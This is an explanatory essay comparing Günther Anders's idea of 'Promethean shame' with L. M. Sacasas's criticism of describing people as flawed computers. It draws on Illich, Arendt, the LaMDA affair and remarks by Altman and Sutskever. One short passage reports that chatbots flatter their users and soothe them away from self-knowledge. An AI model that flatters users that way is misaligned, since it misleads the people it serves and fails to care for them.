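# L. M. Sacasas and Günther Anders on Promethean shame and human obsolescence

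## What did Günther Anders mean by Promethean shame?

The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) called the inferiority people feel before the machines they have made "Promethean shame." He explained the idea in an essay in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956; English title *The Obsolescence of the Human*). By obsolescence he meant that people have fallen behind their own products and come to judge themselves by the products' standards.

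Anders described a habit of measuring a person's worth by the speed and precision of a device. He was writing about early computers, television and the hydrogen bomb, but the habit is easy to recognise now that artificial intelligence (AI) drafts texts, sorts job applications and stands in for therapists. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* makes this case for reading him today. L. M. Sacasas, who writes the newsletter The Convivial Society, criticises a similar habit in talk that treats people as flawed or outdated computers.

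### Anders and his book

Anders was born Günther Stern, the son of the psychologist William Stern, who is best known for his work on the intelligence quotient. He studied under Martin Heidegger and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which closely describes experience as people live it. Husserl supervised the doctorate Anders completed in 1923, according to Fuchs in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. Anders was married to Hannah Arendt from 1929 to 1937.

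Anders fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and moved to the United States three years later. In 1950 he settled in Vienna, where he became known for opposing nuclear weapons (Dawsey 2026, *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*).

The four essays in the 1956 volume discuss Promethean shame, radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and people's blindness to the threat of the atomic bomb. A second volume followed in 1980, and a planned third never appeared. Müller's *Prometheanism* (2016) includes an English translation of the essay on shame and a long commentary. The University of Minnesota Press published his translation of the complete first volume in December 2025, according to Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human*.

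### Born, not made

The essay opens with diary entries from California. On 11 March 1942 Anders joined a guided tour of a technical exhibition with a companion he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines began to work, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back, as if he were ashamed to have brought such clumsy old tools into such refined company. Anders found this so odd that he watched T. instead of the machines. T. did not speak again until long after they had left.

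Anders thought T. was ashamed of having been born rather than manufactured. Engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail, whereas T. owed his existence to conception and birth, a blind and very old process. Because he was ashamed of this origin, he was also ashamed of himself as its faulty result.

The name comes from Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods for human beings. Nineteenth-century Europeans liked to see themselves in him, proud of owing everything to their own efforts. Anders thinks that Prometheus then won too completely. Faced with his own works, he now asks "who am I anyway?", and Anders calls him the court dwarf of his own machine park. He may still want to be self-made, but now because he cannot bear to be the one unmade thing among so many well-made ones, rather than because he resents owing his existence to God or nature.

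When Anders read the entries to people, they told him the idea was absurd, since we built the machines and ought to be proud of them. He questions who "we" are, since ninety-nine per cent of his contemporaries had no part in inventing a computer. Factory workers did help produce the new devices, but each step was so small that it left no trace in the finished product. In Anders's account, a visitor standing before a computer shakes his head and whispers about what *it* can do, and would look ridiculous if he exclaimed at what fine fellows we are.

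Anders argues that T. was ashamed of *not* being a thing. Others thought T. merely illustrated the old complaint that industry turns people into things, but Anders answers that he suffered from the reverse. T. had accepted that the machines were superior, adopted their standards and looked down on himself as if from their side. This is what Anders means when he says that people "desert" to the camp of their devices.

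A tougher critic objected that if machines put people to shame, they do so only metaphorically. Anders responds by defining shame as a failed attempt to recognise oneself. Before some authority whose gaze he would rather escape, a person discovers that he is something he also cannot accept being. Anders gives the example of a man with a hunched back. A moralist tells the man that he has no reason for shame, because he cannot help it. Anders replies that the man is ashamed *because* he cannot help it. A person claims to be free and to be nobody but himself, and then confronts everything he is without having chosen it, such as his body, sex and descent. Anders calls this the "ontic dowry", meaning what comes with existing at all.

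The relation can also run the other way, when the part of us that is not yet an "I" recoils from having to be one. When a stranger asks a small child its name, the child hides in its mother's skirts, because it has lived as part of the family and must suddenly be a separate person.

Promethean shame mostly follows the child's pattern, and Anders's test case is the assembly line. A new worker must, paradoxically, concentrate hard to become automatic. Then the belt runs too fast, his thoughts wander, or he has an itch he wants to scratch. The machine's other parts have no such difficulties. In the film *Modern Times*, Charlie Chaplin played a worker who is horrified to find that he has begun to move like a machine. Anders considers that figure out of date, because his own worker wants to be a cog and is dismayed to find that part of him is still a person.

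Shame is felt in front of some authority, but machines have no eyes, so it is unclear who the worker feels ashamed in front of. Anders says that people do feel that things look at them when they aren't theorising, and he invites readers to try seriously to believe that the bedroom mirror has never seen them. His argument hardly depends on this, though. He notes that the man with the hunched back sits on the tribunal that condemns him, since he shares its idea of how a human body should look. A worker who has adopted the machine's standard can condemn himself in the same way, with nobody watching. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* argues that Promethean shame is historically new because one can feel it without another human being or a god looking on.

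### Human engineering

According to Anders, an American air force instructor told his cadets that man as nature produced him is a "faulty construction". Anders does not care whether this was a joke, because only someone who already thinks of the body as a construction can call it a faulty one.

The instructor Anders imagines would say that human beings are stuck while their devices are free, reversing the usual consolation that living people are more adaptable than rigid machines. Engineers redesign their devices every day, but a rocket builder has much the same body as a cave dweller. The aircraft could fly higher if the pilot could stand it, so the pilot becomes, in Anders's phrase, the saboteur of his own achievements.

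"Human engineering", a term Anders borrows from English, is the attempt to alter people to fit their machines. Candidates train in a freezing chamber if the machine will operate in extreme cold, in a low-pressure chamber for thin air, and in a centrifuge for violent acceleration. The trainers look for the most strain the body can bear, drill the candidates until they are used to it, then increase it slightly and begin again. Unlike a physiologist, who wants to know what the body is like, the human engineer wants to know where it still gives way so that he can fit it to the device.

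Anders describes this as a perversion of supply and demand. Although advertising may plant a desire in a customer, the customer at least appears to be the one who wants something. In human engineering, the device's specifications set the demand, and a human being supplies a suitable body. The intended result is one isolated skill, such as performing a particular hand movement at a given altitude and speed within a given reaction time. The rest of the person is an unavoidable by-product, like the heat of a light bulb.

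Anders objects that people who alter themselves for the sake of their devices give up being their own measure. He rejects outright the idea that the body's natural form must be left alone, since the fact that something exists does not make it binding. He calls the attitude "hybrid humility", a play on hubris, because remaking a human being takes enormous presumption, yet the purpose is self-abasement.

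The training is weak evidence of shame, because an air force would put pilots in a pressure chamber simply to keep them alive. Anders needs the instructor's remark to present this safety measure as an admission of inferiority, and he invented the speeches he builds around that remark.

### Spare men

People are also perishable, and no factory can replace them. When a light bulb burns out, its owner screws in another of the same model, and Anders asks whether the new bulb simply carries on the life of the old one. Each bulb fails, but the model survives until the manufacturer stops making it. He calls this "industrial Platonism", after Plato's doctrine that particular things are copies of lasting Ideas. When the Nazis burned books in 1933, he says, other copies of every page survived, unlike when the library of Alexandria burned.

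A human being has no such second existence. To show that this can cause real shame, Anders recalls visiting a dying man in a Californian hospital in the 1940s. The man asked whether the doctors could "preserve" him, as one preserves fruit, and then complained that they had no "spare men" either. He explained that we have spare things for everything else, and his last words were "Isn't it a shame?"

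Anders reads too much into this memorable scene. In everyday English, "isn't it a shame?" means "isn't it a pity?", and a dying man might well say it without being ashamed of anything. His talk of spare men does show that he compared himself with stock on a shelf and regretted the difference, but we can't tell from his words whether he felt disgrace or only grief.

Anders has a more convincing answer to the objection that modern people are already interchangeable. He agrees that they are interchangeable to an employer, because somebody else can always take over the job. But when the replacement says "I am I", he means a different I, and the person he replaced gains nothing. Humanists used to base a person's value on this irreplaceability, but Anders's patient experienced it as a handicap, a feeling Anders calls the "malaise of uniqueness".

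Anders thinks Promethean shame helps explain the modern hunger for pictures. A photograph lets its subject exist in many copies, somewhat as a mass-produced object does. Film stars, who exist in thousands of copies and stay young in them, have come closest to being branded products. But pictures are still a substitute, because a picture of a person is not another specimen of that person.

### General MacArthur and the electric brain

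Anders uses the Korean War as one public example of humiliation. He writes that General Douglas MacArthur had proposed measures that might have set off a third world war. The people who took the decision away from him gave it to a computer, an "electric brain", instead of making it themselves. After a few seconds, the computer calculated that the war was a losing proposition for the American economy.

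Anders tells this story as common knowledge and names no source. Fuchs and the Political Theology essay on the soul both repeat it on Anders's authority, and Fuchs also says MacArthur fed the data into the machine himself, which Anders does not say. In the usual account, President Truman decided the matter and dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general publicly challenged his conduct of the war. Without better evidence, the story about the computer should not be treated as history.

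The story is still worth following as a thought experiment about delegated judgment. In Anders's telling, the operators could give the machine only what they could express in numbers, so they entered deaths and ruined countries as profit or loss and left out the question of whether the war would be just. People lose their standing to decide because they calculate worse than the machine, and any part of the problem that can't be calculated is no longer considered.

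The machine happened to give the humane answer, but for Anders that changes nothing, because the defeat lay in putting the question to a thing and waiting for its reply. This is the most disputable step in the story. A government that consulted a computer and then weighed its answer against moral considerations would have surrendered much less. Anders reaches his conclusion by stipulating that the government in his story accepted the answer as final.

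In 1952 MacArthur became chairman of the board of Remington Rand, a maker of office machines. Anders suggests that MacArthur took the post to take revenge on the devices, but admits that he may have crossed over into "Philosophy Fiction" here.

### The Promethean gap, and ordinary fear

Anders's other well-known term, the Promethean gap, is easy to confuse with Promethean shame. The gap (also translated as "Promethean gradient" or "discrepancy") is the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. People can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do, and can kill hundreds of thousands from the air but cannot mourn them. Anders mentions an American bomber pilot who tried after the war to take in what he had done, failed, and withdrew to a monastery. Newspapers quoted him a year later as saying "I still don't get it."

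Promethean shame is a feeling that people have and conceal, whereas the Promethean gap explains why people lack other feelings they ought to have. The gap exists whether or not anyone notices it, and someone who has never envied a machine can still press a button without grasping the consequences. The two ideas overlap because Anders counts the mismatch between the device and the human body as one form of the gap, and T. was embarrassed by this mismatch. Toscano, in *The Promethean Gap*, regards the gap as the deeper idea. He notes that Anders extended it in the 1980 volume, where production exceeds what people can use and finally what they can need.

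Promethean shame differs from fear of machines. A frightened person sees the machine as a threat and himself as worth protecting, whereas T. had already conceded that the machines were better. Anders says that for people in T.'s state, the robots in comic strips are disguised wishes.

The shame is also not a worry about employment. The man in the hospital complained that nothing could replace him, which is the opposite of a worker's fear that a machine can replace her. Anders insists that the old quarrel between hand weavers and factories is over, and that the new technology affects everybody who uses its products, whatever their class. Dawsey, writing as a socialist, thinks Anders gives up too much here. If mechanisation rather than capitalism causes the shame, it no longer seems to matter who owns the machines and who profits from them, and it is hard to see who would resist. This is a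 serious objection to Anders's account of the causes, but it does not affect his description of the feeling.

### A shame that nobody reports

When one of Anders's listeners said he had never observed Promethean shame, Anders replied that this may well be true. We know shame mainly from encounters between people, where someone else is there to see it, but Promethean shame arises between a person and a thing. People also try to hide their shame. Because hiding is itself conspicuous, they become ashamed of being ashamed and cover that up too by acting indifferent or even brazen, like someone in a torn dress who carries on as though there were no tear. An observer must therefore infer the shame from how they behave.

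The reply explains why people would not mention the feeling if they had it, but it also makes the claim very hard to refute. T.'s silence counts in its favour, and if T. had seemed at ease, Anders could have called that a disguise. He never says what behaviour at the exhibition would have counted against him. He also doesn't consider more ordinary explanations, such as T. being bored, or being uncomfortable because his companion kept staring at him.

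In the introduction, Anders says that he exaggerates as a method. He argues that some phenomena are invisible to the naked eye and can't be known unless they are enlarged, as with a microscope or telescope. People's feelings are changing more slowly than their technology, so the new feelings are still faint and half-formed. Anders describes where he believes these feelings are heading as if people had already got there. He holds back in one place, saying it would be a "philosophical exaggeration" to claim that everyone shares the dying man's wish to exist in several copies.

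The essay can't establish how many people felt Promethean shame in 1956, or how strongly, because Anders exaggerates without saying by how much. The exhibition, the instructor's quip and the hospital visit can still show a reader what the shame would look like. The reader may then recognise it in himself, which Anders expressly allows as a kind of evidence.

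## What does Sacasas take from Anders, and where do they differ?

Sacasas's main essays on this subject show no debt to Anders. Sacasas usually names the thinkers he draws on, but he does not mention Anders in The Convivial Society's *The Human-Built World Is Not Built For Humans* (2021), the essay closest to Anders's theme. He also does not mention Anders in a long interview with the magazine Wayfare about his influences, or in his newsletters on AI from 2 and 16 June 2026. A comparison of the two therefore has to rest on what Sacasas wrote about technology and about other thinkers.

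Nicholas Carr, another critic of digital technology, explicitly applies the term "Promethean shame" to AI. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) reprints a passage in which Carr quotes Anders on a man seeing a computer work for the first time. The machine, Anders wrote, "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame." Carr considers this one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people confront generative AI. He also wrote the praise for an e-book of Sacasas's old blog posts.

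### Sacasas and his teachers

Sacasas became interested in technology through theology. As a graduate student, he read a book by the sociologist Craig Gay, who asked why many Christians profess their faith but live as if it made no difference. Part of Gay's answer was that economic and technological structures form people's habits, whatever they say they believe. One chapter introduced Sacasas to Lewis Mumford, Hannah Arendt, Martin Heidegger and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. He later wrote a blog, The Frailest Thing, for about ten years, and then the newsletter. He told Wayfare that his day job is running the Christian Study Center in Gainesville, Florida, which brings Christian thought to a university setting.

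The newsletter's title is a homage to Ellul's *The Technological Society* and to *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) by the historian and social critic Ivan Illich. Illich called a society convivial if it has tools of human scale that anyone can master and that extend people's abilities without making them dependent. He thought that people in industrial society come to rely instead on goods and services they cannot provide for themselves. Neighbours stop looking after one another and leave the work to companies and agencies.

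Sacasas adds that people no longer feel secure and competent in the world. This resembles Promethean shame but has a different cause. Illich's dependent person could recover some confidence by learning to grow food or nurse a sick relative. Anders's companion T., however, would still have hidden his hands at the exhibition even if he had been an excellent carpenter.

Sacasas takes an idea that resembles the Promethean gap from Arendt, who was Anders's wife until 1937. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she worried that people might become unable to think and speak about what they can do, because the mathematics behind their technology can't be put into ordinary language. The Convivial Society's *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious* (2026) extends this worry to AI agents. Sacasas argues that as people hand over more tasks, activity builds up that no human is judging or overseeing,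 and he compares this activity to the unconscious. Arendt's concern was political, since citizens who can't discuss what they are doing no longer govern themselves. Anders's bomber pilot had a different difficulty, because he knew what he had done and could have told anyone about it but could not take it in.

Sacasas also borrowed Arendt's notion of superfluous people in *Superfluous People, the Ideology of Silicon Valley, and The Origins of Totalitarianism*, published on The Frailest Thing. People are superfluous in this sense when a system has made them so predictable that it can easily replace them. Sacasas sees a milder version in automation and in social media that condition their users, though he says he does not expect death camps any time soon. The comparison stretches Arendt's idea considerably, because she was describing regimes that destroyed individuality by terror. It also differs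 from Anders, whose dying man in California was upset that nobody could replace him.

### The domino player and the beacon

The 2021 essay begins with the news that the US House of Representatives had just passed an infrastructure bill. The bill included money for research on beacons that cyclists and pedestrians would wear so that self-driving cars could detect them. The story reminded Sacasas of a sentence Illich wrote in the early 1970s, which says that modern man tries to build an entirely man-made world and finds that this works only if he is "constantly remaking himself to fit it."

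Illich described a Mexican village where no more than a dozen cars passed each day. A speeding car killed a man who was playing dominoes on the newly surfaced road in front of his house, where he had probably sat since he was young. The tourist who told Illich about it was deeply upset, but still said that the man "had it coming to him." Sacasas imagines a future bystander saying the same of a cyclist who wasn't wearing her beacon. Sacasas had been drilling his own children to watch for cars at every moment, and it now struck him as absurd that a child should need such training just to walk about safely.

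This is the pattern Anders found in human engineering, where the aircraft's specifications came first and the pilot's body had to match them. But nobody in Sacasas's examples is ashamed. The domino player was not trying to measure up to a car, and a cyclist could wear a beacon while resenting the people who made it necessary. The tourist comes closest to having "deserted" to the camp of the machines, as Anders put it, by judging a dead man according to what the road required of him.

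Sacasas comes closer to Anders when he quotes a later remark by Illich about careers. Illich thought that by 2000 it was no longer enough for ambitious people to tolerate economic conditions: "One has to learn to identify with them." Such a person sides with the system against himself, as T. did. Sacasas uses the remark as another example of adaptation and doesn't ask how that person feels.

Sacasas's claim is easier to check than Anders's because it concerns what people have to do, which an observer can see. But the beacon is weak evidence for it, because a research budget does not oblige anyone to wear one. Every environment also demands some adjustment. Children who grew up beside rivers or among horses had to learn caution too, and people don't conclude from this that rivers are hostile to human beings. The domino story is more persuasive because the man had probably neither wanted nor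 needed the road. Other people got the benefit, and he had to change his habits or die. A cyclist with a beacon would be somewhere in between, because she would be safer but would be carrying equipment to solve a problem that carmakers had introduced.

Sacasas quotes a more radical version from Ellul, who pointed out that the people who are supposed to master technology have already been formed by it, from their schooling to the way they cross at traffic lights, so they cannot judge it independently. Taken literally, this would disqualify Ellul as well, but Sacasas does not go that far. He says he reads Illich and Ellul because they make him think harder about his own complicity, and he accepts that a reader may end up disagreeing with them.

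In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), Sacasas applies the argument to AI in much stronger terms. He says that a person can put a tool down, whereas AI is an environment that changes even careful users from within. He offers two stories, which he labels as anecdotes. A reader at a company of 600,000 people reported that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist said he could feel his own judgment shifting. Neither story shows that AI caused the change, or how common it is.

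e-flux's *Unworldliness* retells Anders's parable of an evil gnome who "cures" a blind man by making him blind to his own blindness as well. Sacasas's careful users are in a similar position, because they believe their care has protected them. He suspects that this confidence makes things worse. But if feeling unaffected counts as a symptom, it is hard to know what a user could say to show that he really was unaffected. Anders had the same difficulty with shame.

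The two also agree about machines that put people at ease. Anders coined a word, translated as "cozification", for the way something alien can appear familiar. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) applies it to chatbots that flatter their users. Sacasas describes the chatbot as a kind of anti-therapist that soothes people and steers them away from knowing themselves.

### Two accounts of human nature

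Sacasas told Wayfare that one of his theological pillars is that "the body is good and its limitations are good." He bases this on the Christian doctrines of creation, the incarnation and the resurrection of the body, which all affirm embodied life. He also follows the American farmer and writer Wendell Berry, who says in a poem that we live the given life and not the planned one. Berry's example of a good limit is a small plot of land that can keep yielding indefinitely if it is properly cared for. Zachary Davis, the interviewer, added the example of a person who turns down an exciting move to another city to look after ageing parents.

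Anders starts from the opposite premise, that human beings have no fixed nature and no natural place in the world. Other animals are born more or less fitted to their surroundings, but people have to make a world of their own. RealClearBooks quotes his formula that "artificiality is the nature of human beings." He therefore sees nothing wrong with living among artificial things. His complaint, as Political Theology explains, is that modern products far exceed any measure drawn from human needs.

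Sacasas once attacked a view very like this one, though he was answering other people. In *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel argued that human nature changes along with our tools and so cannot be a stable standard for judging them. They called human beings "cyborgs", hybrids of animal and machine, and said that the real question was who owns the machines. Their evidence was that the human hand may have evolved to handle stone tools. Sacasas replied in The Frailest Thing's *Cyborg Discourse Is Useless* that this took many millennia and tells us little about a device that came out last year. He added that calling our species essentially technological is itself an account of human nature. He also argued that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must think it is bad for people, and must therefore have some idea of what people are for.

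This applies to Anders to some extent. He talks about human needs, and he objects when people stop being their own measure, so he must think that some ways of living are better for us than others. But he needs only a thin idea of the human. He can say that people should set their own ends without saying what those ends are, and without treating the body as a design that nobody may alter. Sacasas at one point asks for little more. He wants to judge technology by what suits "the sorts of creatures we presently are", which leaves open whether we were always such creatures or will remain so.

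Anders and Sacasas would disagree about a drug that slowed ageing. Suppose a woman wants it so that she can see her grandchildren grow up. Anders objected to human engineering because it fits people to what devices require, but he could hardly object to the drug on those grounds, because she wants it for her own reasons. Sacasas would probably hesitate. He was struck by the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of a trend towards treating death as an engineering problem, and he thinks something important disappears when people see death that way. He says only that our limits "don't necessarily exist to be transcended", which leaves room for medicine, but he gives no rule for telling a limit we should accept from an illness we should cure.

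Anders's test is clearer, but it doesn't account for the person who may sincerely want to be altered because he already judges himself by the standards of machines. The dying man who regretted that there were no "spare men" would have been delighted to have a spare, and Anders himself treats that wish as a symptom. So Anders has to ask why a person wants the change as well as whether he wants it, and he needs a view about which reasons are healthy.

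Sacasas quotes Berry's prediction that the world will divide into people who want to live as creatures and people who would rather live as machines (Belshaw, *The madman is the man who has lost everything except his reason*). T. plainly belongs to the second group. Anders fits neither group, since he refused to envy machines but did not believe in a creator.

### Whether the answer needs God

Sacasas's theology applies directly to T.'s shame at having been born. In April 2026, RealClearReligion's *AI as Christian Heresy* carried the opening of an essay he wrote for the magazine Comment. He later summarised the essay as arguing that we might find our humanity in our capacity to receive the gift of existence, and not in our capabilities. If life is a gift, T. had no reason to be ashamed that nobody designed him to a specification, and he would have been wrong to wish he had made himself.

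Calling the body a gift might not console anyone, just as the moralist could not talk Anders's man with the hunched back out of his shame. T. already knows that he received his body without choosing it, and that is his complaint. The idea helps only if he already trusts the giver or is already glad of what he got. In the Wayfare interview, Davis contrasted the idea of a gift with Heidegger's "thrownness", the thought that we find ourselves flung into existence. Anders, Heidegger's former student, stayed much closer to thrownness.

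A secular reader can keep part of the answer. Gratitude in the full sense needs somebody to thank, and without God there is nobody to thank for existence itself. A secular reader can still thank the people who fed and taught them, whose care nobody manufactured either, and can be glad to be alive without thanking anyone. Illich himself kept a candle burning among friends for the stranger who might arrive, and who was also Christ, but a secular reader can keep all of his conviviality, because asking whether a tool leaves people more capable or more dependent requires no faith.

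Sacasas makes a mostly secular case of his own in The Convivial Society's *Do Not Resign From Life* (2026). He argues, without appealing to God, that people should use their abilities because doing so makes them happy, whether or not a machine can do the same things. In a footnote, he concedes that nobody can say what makes people happy without "some account of what we are as human beings." That account could come from Genesis, but it could equally come from Aristotle or ordinary experience of what people enjoy.

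Tyler Austin Harper doubts that secular thinkers can manage this. In The Atlantic's *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (2026), he borrows the scholar Leif Weatherby's phrase "remainder humanism" for defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do, which leaves less to defend every year. Christians avoid the problem, Harper says, because they think people matter as images of God, whatever robots can do. He doesn't insist that critics become religious, but he thinks that unless they believe in some universal human essence, they will struggle to appreciate what AI threatens to take away. Anders is an awkward case for Harper because he believed in neither God nor a fixed human essence, yet he described the humiliation of people by machines in more detail than most believers have. He did, however, have trouble explaining why people ought not to feel humiliated.

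Some Christian writers have nevertheless drawn on Anders. Public Discourse (2026) uses the Promethean gap to argue that technology frees us from the authority of natural limits, "let alone God-given ends", and offers no new norms in their place. First Things has announced a lecture by the theologian Carl Trueman, "Prometheus Ashamed", for 10 December 2026. Anders would have accepted that technology offers no new norms, but not that natural limits had authority in the first place, since he denied that a thing is binding merely because it exists.

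Anders was willing to borrow from religious practice. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, devised spiritual exercises for his own time, and according to Political Theology, Anders thought we need new ones to train ourselves to comprehend what we can now do. Sacasas offers something comparable, a list of forty-one questions to ask about any technology, such as how it affects oneself and one's community. He told Wayfare that the exact list hardly matters, because its purpose is to make people pay attention.

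The two kinds of exercise have different aims, though. Anders wants to stretch people's imagination and feeling until they are equal to what people have built. Sacasas, following Illich, would rather have tools that suit people as they already are. Anders's approach is better for the hydrogen bomb, because no one can use such a weapon on a human scale, and people who can't imagine its effects may still have to decide about it. Sacasas's advice is more practical for a phone or a chatbot, because a person can often use it less or leave it alone without first stretching her imagination and feeling.

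## How does talk about AI come to treat people as inferior computers?

In a 2023 podcast interview with the Christian magazine Plough, Sacasas traced the habit to a metaphor that people reverse without noticing. They make sense of a new machine by comparing it to a human ability, and later they understand the ability by comparing it to the machine. The first comparison is often useful, but Sacasas called the second a danger, or at least a temptation.

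The word "computer" once meant a person who calculated for a living. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing modelled his abstract computing machine on a human being doing sums on paper, and ninety years later people ask whether human beings are themselves computers.

### Storage and remembering

Sacasas first noticed the reversal in talk about memory. Engineers reasonably used the word "memory" for the part of a computer that stores information and returns it on request, since people also retain things. But they borrowed only one feature of remembering. Sacasas told Plough that human remembering is a "complicated, embodied, moral thing" and much more than storage.

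Suppose a man promises to visit his sister in hospital and forgets. If his phone had lost the appointment, he would call it defective and have it repaired. His sister's complaint is different, because he owed it to her to remember. Now suppose he does go. The smell of the ward may remind him of their father's last illness before he tries to recall anything, and the memory may make him gentler with her. Opening a file on a computer does not alter the file or make the computer gentler.

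In The Convivial Society's *Re-sourcing the Mind*, Sacasas explains what people give up when they move their memory elsewhere. He retells Plato's story of King Thamus, who doubted the gift of writing because his people would rely on external signs and neglect their own "internal resources." Sacasas thinks that what a person remembers shapes how she understands new things, so she loses something by storing her memories elsewhere, even if she can still look them up. He takes an example from the writer Matthew Crawford, who talked to a father who had used ChatGPT to write a toast for his daughter's wedding. Sacasas thinks we find out what we feel partly by struggling to say it, and the father skipped that struggle, though the guests may have heard a better speech.

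Once remembering is defined as storage, people are bound to compare badly with computers. A cheap phone holds more text than anyone could memorise and reproduces it unaltered, so a person begins to look like a phone with faulty storage. Sacasas did not take this last step in the interview, but it explains how describing people as computers leads to a low opinion of them, since they are then judged only on what computers do well.

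The history is more complicated than he suggests. In a footnote to the same essay, he quotes Augustine, who wrote around the year 400 of the "fields and vast palaces of memory" and the treasures they hold. People therefore thought of memory as a store long before electronic computers existed. The computer may have changed the kind of store they imagine, from a palace where Augustine said he walked about and met himself to a disk with nobody inside.

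Even critics of the metaphor find it hard to avoid. Susannah Black Roberts, one of Plough's two hosts, said that fallen human beings need to be "rebooted", and immediately noticed that she had used the metaphor herself. Sacasas doesn't want to ban such language. He compared it with Thomas Aquinas's view that our words about God are analogies. An analogy can be truthful, as long as people remember that it is an analogy.

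Black Roberts also came closer than Sacasas to Anders's subject. Psalm 115 warns that people who make idols will become like them. She feared that people would start to think they are AIs, or feel obsolete beside the things they had made. Sacasas took up the first fear and talked about how people change their speech to suit a machine.

### Coaching a reporter

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was sentient. Google announced the next month that it was firing him, according to Silk's *LaMDA, Lemoine, and the Problem with Sentience* (2022). Nitasha Tiku, the reporter who broke the story, had talked to LaMDA herself, and when her questions produced nothing remarkable, Lemoine coached her on how to phrase them.

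In *LaMDA, Lemoine, and the Allures of Digital Re-enchantment*, published in The Convivial Society, Sacasas was tempted to call this the most useful revelation of the affair. He thought it illustrated how machines often work only to the extent that people learn to conform to them. He quoted Noah Millman, who had written that algorithms are training us to be "algorithmically tractable."

Peter Mommsen, Plough's other host, said that everyone has learned to type good questions into Google and that this doesn't seem so tragic. Sacasas answered that someone using a search engine knows what she is doing, whereas someone talking to a chatbot can slip into believing that it understands her. He added that he wasn't sure people should worry much about it.

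His caution is sensible, because people often adjust their speech to toddlers and foreigners without thinking less of themselves. Tiku's case is also an odd example of a machine setting the standard, since Lemoine was helping her make LaMDA sound like a person. The episode is better evidence that Lemoine supplied some of the personality he found in the machine. Later chatbots need far less coaching to hold a fluent conversation.

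### Crooked timber

Computers did not create the preference for predictable people. In *The Myth of the Machine*, published in The Convivial Society, Sacasas argues that modern institutions modelled their ideals of objectivity and impartiality on the way machines work, automatically and supposedly without values. By these ideals, an official does her job best when any other official in her place would make the same decisions.

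In his 2023 essay *Embrace Your Crookedness*, Sacasas defends the opposite qualities. He starts from W. H. Auden's lines "You shall love your crooked neighbor / With your crooked heart." "Crooked" can mean corrupt, but it can also just mean bent, and a bend is not necessarily a fault to correct.

Immanuel Kant wrote in a 1784 essay that "out of the crooked timber of humanity, no straight thing was ever made." He meant that people given power will abuse it. Sacasas also hears in the line the annoyance of an administrator who finds people difficult material to work with. Kant opens the essay by observing that annual tables from large countries show marriages, births and deaths following stable laws, however free each decision may be. Sacasas sees in this an early form of the wish to manage people by prediction, though he admits he may be misreading Kant.

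He probably is, at least in part. Kant concluded that no ruler could be perfectly just, because the ruler would be made of the same crooked timber as everyone else. His conclusion is a warning against the schemes that worry Sacasas.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham suits his argument better. Bentham wished that people wore their own names on their foreheads and lived in glass houses. Everyone would then act in view of everyone else, observers would record each gesture that affected the general happiness, and eventually there would be "no moral enigmas."

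Sacasas's modern example, again from Crawford, is a self-driving car that Google was testing in 2009. At a four-way stop, the car waited for the other cars to halt completely, as the rule required. They didn't, so it blocked the junction until somebody rebooted it. Some years later, the engineer in charge of the programme said he was learning from the experience that human beings need to be "less idiotic."

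The car couldn't handle the way people actually drive, and the engineer blamed the people. But he had a point, which Sacasas doesn't discuss. People made the rule about stopping to prevent collisions, and drivers who roll through junctions sometimes kill someone, so an engineer can want drivers to stop without wanting them to be machines.

About ten years before this essay, Sacasas had proposed, as a corollary to Kant's remark, that if people do make something straight out of human timber, they will have done it by stripping out the humanity. By crookedness he means whatever makes a person hard to predict and slow to deal with, including her whims and the mistakes she learns from. A person's crookedness reflects her friendships and losses, as a tree's bends reflect the rain and soil it had.

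The corollary is too strong as a general rule. A surgeon who counts the swabs the same way before closing every patient has standardized part of her conduct without losing any of her humanity. The corollary is more persuasive when applied to a whole life, because a surgeon who also had to grieve by checklist would have lost a good deal of her humanity.

### Altman, Sutskever and Musk

In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered a question about AI's electricity use by saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (2026). Altman counted about twenty years of life and all the food a person eats in that time, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. In his view, a fair comparison is between the energy a person uses to answer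 a question and the energy a trained model uses, and by that measure AI has probably caught up. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

Altman's remark closely fits the reversed metaphor. Engineers took the word "training" from people and applied it to models, as Black Roberts pointed out in 2023. Altman applied it back to a child, treating her meals as inputs needed before she can give useful answers.

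He did not say that people are inferior, and his arithmetic may be right. In 2025 he said a ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. A human brain runs on roughly twenty watts, so that much energy would power it for about a minute, and many questions take a person longer than that to answer.

Altman was wrong to count food, because parents don't feed a child to get answers from her, and she would need to eat even if she never answered anything. He also counted all of human evolution and science only on the human side of the comparison, although language models learn from what earlier generations wrote.

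Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, made a similar comparison without the accounting. In a speech at the University of Toronto, which Shimabukuro (2025) dates to 6 June 2025, he said "The brain is a biological computer" and asked why "the digital computer, a digital brain" could not do the same things. Within two sentences, he called the brain a computer and the computer a brain. But he did not rank people below the machines of the day. He expected AI eventually to do everything people can do, but he called current AI "so deficient", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*.

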